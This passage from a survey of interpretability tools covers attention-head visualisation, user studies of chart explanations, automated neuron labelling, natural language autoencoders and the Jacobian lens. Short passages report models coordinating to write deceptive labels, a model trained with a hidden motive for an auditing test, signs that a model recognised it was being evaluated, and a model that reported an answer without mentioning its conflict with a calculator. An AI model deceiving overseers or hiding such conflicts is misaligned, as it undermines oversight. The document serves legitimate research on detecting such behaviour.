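The researchers could explain much of the "Ivory" example. The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had moved Zambia-related features to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity, "chikumbuso". The coloured text could not have revealed this, because the colours show tokens rather than the features active on them. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. But across the other 51 African countries they tried, the median was only 0.27, so being a different country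 from Zambia accounts for only part of the attention from "Ivory".

Browsing examples does not always produce a hypothesis clear enough to test. Earlier research had studied another head for its role in answering multiple-choice questions, but none of the head's top examples in HeadVis was a multiple-choice question. The HeadVis researchers' best guess is that the head picks out whatever the model is about to mention. They could not state this precisely enough to check it against every example, so they remain unsure whether the head has one behaviour or many.

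### Data scientists and misleading charts

Luger and colleagues could follow up a guess with their own experiments. Many people who use explanations of AI models see only the display, so it matters how well they read it.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use one of two popular tools. One fits a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, and users can look at each curve. The other, SHAP, uses a method from game theory to divide credit for a prediction among the inputs. The models used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

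The researchers built six common problems into the task. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which produced a spike in the charts at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed that something was wrong. Only one noticed that three job categories were really the same. The participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted as finding one. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

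In a survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw correct charts, and the rest saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. Compared with people who saw the correct charts, those who saw the rearranged ones were less confident in the model, but they considered the explanations just as reasonable and the model just as ready to use. For each of the three types of chart, at most 5.6% could accurately describe what the score meant.

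In the survey, participants who read the charts more accurately were more confident that they understood them, with a correlation of 0.49. More experienced participants also read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model.

Kaur and colleagues used tabular data and fairly simple models, so their numbers do not transfer directly to displays of neural networks. They also had no group without charts, so they could not measure whether the charts increased misplaced trust or merely failed to prevent it. The results with the rearranged charts are still good evidence that many people accept an explanation without checking whether it makes sense.

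### Can people tell when a classifier is wrong?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested visual explanations of image classifiers in 19 experiments, each with 50 people recruited online. It compared Grad-CAM with three classifiers designed to be easier to interpret. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions and displays it as a heatmap. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the photograph with prototypes, which are small patches from training photographs. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a series of yes-or-no decisions.

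In the first task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was right. In the second, they saw explanations for four possible answers and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would give 25%. The researchers used photographs of similar bird species and hid the species names, so that participants had to rely on the explanations. The table shows the percentages for the bird photographs:

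| Method | Right predictions that people accepted | Wrong predictions that people accepted | Correct choice when the classifier was right | Correct choice when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 | 32.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 | Not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 | Not tested |

People shown Grad-CAM heatmaps accepted wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. They were good at picking the correct answer when the classifier had also picked it, but did no better than chance when the classifier was wrong.

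In a further task, people used the same four Grad-CAM maps to identify the answer the classifier had given, rather than the correct one. When the classifier was wrong, they identified its answer 53.6% of the time but the correct answer only 26.4% of the time. They learned something about the classifier from the heatmaps, but not enough to correct it.

Standard scores for heatmaps did not predict these results. Three measures of how well the Grad-CAM maps located the object had almost no correlation with people's confidence in the predictions. A developer who improved those scores might therefore not be helping users.

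People still wanted the explanations. On average, they said they would choose a classifier without them only if it was 6.2% more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate in high-risk ones. They rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, but lowered that rating to 3.5 after learning their own scores.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* asked people for overly fine ratings of vague qualities and hid activation values on which the prototype methods rely. These objections are a good reason to be cautious about the figures for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, but they do not explain the poor results for Grad-CAM. Kim, Meister and colleagues point out that *HIVE*'s participants were not bird experts, and that experts might use the same explanations better.

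### User studies from 2025 and 2026

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts a mechanistic-interpretability technique for non-experts, points out that almost all the evidence on how people read interpretability displays concerns other kinds of method. Recent experiments with language-model tools have started to fill this gap, but most ask people how they feel about a display.

*Neural Transparency* (2025) tested a display that shows how a chatbot's standing instructions affect its activations. People trusted the system more after using it but were no more confident that they could predict its behaviour. The researchers see the second result as a good sign, because the display did not make people overconfident, and they argue that it can support informed consent. But there was no sign that people could predict the chatbot better, and whether their extra trust is justified depends on how well the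 display matches the model and how well the chatbot behaves.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people saw a language model's explanations of AI visualisations, then described whether they felt their understanding or trust had changed. The researchers sorted the answers by searching for particular words, and counted 62.5% as reporting a gain in one or both. This figure measures only how people felt, and the researchers acknowledge that their sorting method has limited validity.

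In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested how well people understood their tool, which combines word heatmaps, a PCA plot and circuit graphs with written explanations. Eighteen computer-science students answered three multiple-choice questions about each of the tool's three pages. Novices averaged 95% and the most experienced students 100%. Experience had no statistically significant effect on the scores, so Eidt and Feldhus suggest that the tool reduced the barriers for beginners.

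That conclusion is too strong for this experiment. With only 18 students and nearly perfect scores, an effect of experience would be hard to detect. The researchers also didn't describe a comparison group without the explanations, so the questions may have been easy. Students often relied on the person running the session for context. The students' comments are more useful than their scores. They found the heatmap the hardest display to use, and the main circuit graph often overwhelmed them. The PCA plot got the highest possible median rating for clarity, although such plots can mislead.

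*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) directly measured how well people could predict an AI's answers, though the AI was simulated and was not a language model. It classified series of data by the peaks and troughs in one small region. Because the researchers had written its rule, they knew which region mattered and could make explanations that were correct to different degrees. More correct explanations did not necessarily lead to better predictions, and even with fully correct ones, only some participants became highly accurate. Real attribution methods make more complex errors than the simulated explanations did, and those errors might affect people differently.

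## Are written explanations replacing pictures?

Kim and colleagues report that the three experts who tested DECODE, the tool for checking feature labels, spent between half a minute and just over a minute on each judgement. At a minute per feature, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to review the 30 million features that Lindsey and colleagues used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers therefore have language models write the descriptions, and some tools from 2026 describe a model's activations in words without using a dictionary of features.

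### Scoring a label by what it predicts

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the procedure. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and picked the 20 that most activated each neuron. They gave GPT-4 these passages, with the activation on each token, and it wrote a short description of the neuron. They then gave a simulator, also GPT-4, only the description and some text, and it predicted the neuron's activation on every token.

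The score is the correlation between the actual activations a and the predictions p:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

where ā and p̄ are the averages. Here is an invented neuron with two candidate labels:

| Token | Actual activation | Predicted from "names of months" | Predicted from "words about time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| is | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
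| cold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| month | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.97** | **0.79** |

The second label is too broad but still scores 0.79, because the sentence contains no time word that the neuron ignores. Adding the word "hour", on which the neuron's actual activation is 0, would lower the second label's score to 0.57 and leave the first label's at 0.97. The score therefore depends on the text as well as the label. Bills and colleagues did notice during the project that GPT-4's explanations were too broad.

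OpenAI acknowledges in its summary, published under the same title, that the vast majority of these early explanations scored badly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about 0.3%, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did. Atkinson and Feucht add that scores fell in later layers and fell sharply when the model being explained was larger, which is discouraging for a method meant to scale.

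A high score also says nothing about what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might tell the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, and the same label would fit both. A second score, based on intervention, addresses this by replacing the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measuring how much the model's output changes:

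ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

If the predictions change the output by 0.02 and the constant average changes it by 0.05, the score is 0.6. Calculating this score takes much more computation than the correlation, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. But later tests of the same labels found high error rates even in the highest-confidence explanations, and little or no evidence that the neurons caused the model to use the concepts named in their labels.

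### Better units, scores and experiments

Bills and colleagues got better explanations by labelling directions in the activations instead of individual neurons. They searched for directions that were easy to explain by alternately writing a label and adjusting the direction to fit it. In one layer, the average score rose from 0.147 for neurons to 0.718 for these directions. But the procedure selects directions because GPT-4 can describe them, which doesn't show that the model uses them. Sparse autoencoders avoid this bias because they find directions before any labels are written.

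Newer scores replace the simulated activations with simpler tests. Kim and colleagues use three, each with 0.5 as the score for guessing:

| Score | Test |
|---|---|
| Detection | Given the label, a language model decides which passages activate the feature |
| Fuzzing | Given the label, a language model tells correctly marked tokens from randomly marked ones |
| Embedding | Software checks whether the label is closer in meaning to passages that activate the feature than to others |

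Comparing the scores can help locate a mistake in a label. A high detection score with a low fuzzing score suggests that the label describes the general subject but misses which words matter. But broad labels can still score well, because the passages that don't activate the feature are sampled at random. For example, the label "words about time" is enough to distinguish sentences about May from sentences about plumbing.

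Another improvement was to let the labelling model run experiments. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an agent that examines images to write descriptions of units in image networks. It collects dataset examples and has other software generate or edit images to test its guesses. On artificial neurons with known meanings, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those written by people.

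### When the label is right and the feature is wrong

In the DECODE study, one expert compared two features in Google's Gemma-2-9B. The first activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the second only on "state". The second feature's label, "references to 'state'", was accurate. But the first feature seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state", so the autoencoder had split one pattern arbitrarily. The expert noticed this only because DECODE displayed the two sets of examples together.

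To measure how much the experts contributed, Kim and colleagues compared their categories with a reference set of 233 features. One of the researchers chose the categories in this set after reading suggestions from the language model Claude Opus 4.8, so the set is a careful opinion rather than the truth. The measure, macro-F1, averages performance over the five categories, so rare ones count as much as common ones.

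| Who assigned the categories | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert, with a classifier extending the judgements | 0.37–0.41 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |
| One expert's own judgements only | 0.60–0.65 |
| The classifier's extensions only | 0.23–0.29 |

Of the features whose examples had nothing in common, the automatic scores identified only 10% and classed 58% as well explained. Experts found 67% to 87% of these features in their sessions. But the classifier meant to extend the experts' judgements to the whole dictionary did badly, partly because the reference set contains many difficult cases. DECODE therefore helps people find failures, but there are still too few people to review the whole dictionary.

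The study also showed how a written label can influence what someone sees. One expert read the summary "missing" before looking at a feature's examples, searched for that idea, found few matches and rejected the label. The expert later noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted the label. This happened with three features, but not to the two experts who looked at the examples first. Kim and colleagues recommend showing the evidence before the explanation.

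Human review may matter more if a labelling model might write deceptive labels. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which language models coordinated to do so.

### Describing a whole activation in words

A feature label describes one direction across many texts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead describe everything they can in the activation vector at one token. Their method uses three copies of a language model. The target model stays unchanged and supplies an activation h. The verbaliser receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only z and tries to recover h. Training minimises the squared error

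L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8), the reconstruction is (0.8, 0.6) and the average activation is (0.2, 0.4). The reconstruction's squared error is 0.08, while guessing the average would give 0.32. If this were typical, the FVE would be 1 − 0.08/0.32 = 0.75. The real systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

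The reconstructor learns from its errors in the usual way. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to good reconstructions. The objective doesn't require those descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved.

To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. They also used a Kullback–Leibler penalty to keep the text readable. These measures resemble the penalties that stop a feature visualisation from turning into noise, and in both cases it is unclear how much of the result comes from the measures themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, which they did not study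 carefully.

They checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Evidence from edits and audits

If a description captures something the model uses, editing it should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote "starving rabbit" at the end of a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot. The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The model then ended the couplet with "ferocious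 mouse".

The edit worked about half the time and sometimes produced odd text. It might also have worked simply by making the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem by using an edit that didn't name the desired answer. The user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description increased odd answers more than a random change to the activation did. This is better evidence that the description had captured how the model represented the rule. However, the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version.

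The most convincing case involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Russian appeared in the descriptions well before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers guessed that someone had translated training prompts into English and left the answers in the original language. They then found training data of this kind, which is evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the descriptions.

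Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motive. AI auditors with the new tool identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors without the tool. The tool clearly helped, but auditors using it still failed in most attempts.

### Invented details

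Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions contain false statements at a substantial rate, and that further training did not reduce the rate. One description of the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

General themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tended to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to show whether a particular claim was true. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking important findings by other methods.

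Claims about what a model represents but does not say are much harder to check than claims about the prompt, which anyone can check by reading it. According to Anthropic, the descriptions for 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations. When the researchers made test prompts more realistic, the percentage fell or stayed the same, as it should. They warn, however, that the figures are useful only for comparisons. In one test, the model's written reasoning mentioned the testing more often than the descriptions did, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer.

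The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it can fill gaps with plausible guesses. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a particular sentence. The method also requires a lot of computation. Training a version for the open model Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on 16 high-end processors, and describing transcripts of more than about 10,000 tokens in full is impractical.

### The Jacobian lens

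*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) presents Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which lists single words instead of writing sentences and needs less computation. Like the logit lens, it turns an activation from the middle of a model into a score for every token in the vocabulary, but it first corrects for how later layers change the activation's form.

A Jacobian is a table of gradients. Here it records how much each component of the final layer's vector changes when each component of an earlier vector changes slightly. The researchers calculated these gradients for 1,000 prompts and averaged them:

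J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t)

The average covers all tokens t and every token t′ from t onwards, so the lens includes words the model might say later as well as the next one. To read an activation h, the software calculates

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where W and norm are the score table and rescaling step of the logit lens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves the vector unchanged.

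J can correct the logit lens's reading of the invented model whose first layer stored its two components in the opposite order. That layer stored (2, 0) as (0, 2), so the logit lens showed "Paris" instead of "the". If the other updates don't depend on these components, J is a table that swaps them. It turns (0, 2) back into (2, 0), and the lens then shows "the".

Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate what a vector generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in one sentence. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model said "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

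The lens also showed words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. While the model copied an unrelated sentence and silently worked out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In the model with the hidden motive, it showed "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated prompts, while the logit lens showed neither word.

These lists leave out a great deal. A few lens words never account for more than 10% of an activation's variance. Concepts without a single-token name are missing or split up, as when "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them. Some lists make no sense, especially in the first third of the layers.

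Readers can also infer too much from a clear word. Researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about a topic, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The topic appeared in the lens anyway, and "damn" appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the same model before its training as an assistant. "Damn" might mean that the model noticed its failure, but the researchers call this interpretation speculative because they have not shown that the failure, rather than the instruction itself, produced the word.

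Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, and Neuronpedia lets visitors try the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders on open models.

### Words inside a display

Text has practical advantages over pictures. Software can search, group and summarise thousands of descriptions, and a sentence can name an abstract idea that no heatmap shows. A description can also prompt a question nobody had thought to ask, as happened with the answers in Russian.

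But descriptions replace the evidence with someone's conclusion. Readers need to see the examples to judge whether a label is right. The 2018 argument that words lose detail used floppy ears as its example, and the two "sta" features show that it also applies to language models. Words are also poor at showing structure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their descriptions don't show the geometry of a model's representations or the algorithms it uses. Ameisen and colleagues' grids for addition showed such structure directly, and exposed labels that were wrong.

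The newest tools still use visual displays. The Jacobian lens comes with a viewer that shows the top word for every token and layer in a table, much like the original logit lens. Users can pin a word to see its rank across the layers and the text, both as a heatmap and as lines. In the natural language autoencoder paper, readers click on highlighted tokens to open the descriptions, and a line chart shows how often those descriptions mention Russian during a conversation.

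Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used an attribution graph to check what the descriptions suggested. They had rigged a calculator to give Opus 4.6 the answer 492 to a sum, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had calculated 491 before using the tool. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and this feature outweighed the one for the calculator's answer.

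One of the DECODE experts wanted a more direct check than any label or fixed set of examples, and asked for a box where they could type new text and see whether the feature activated.
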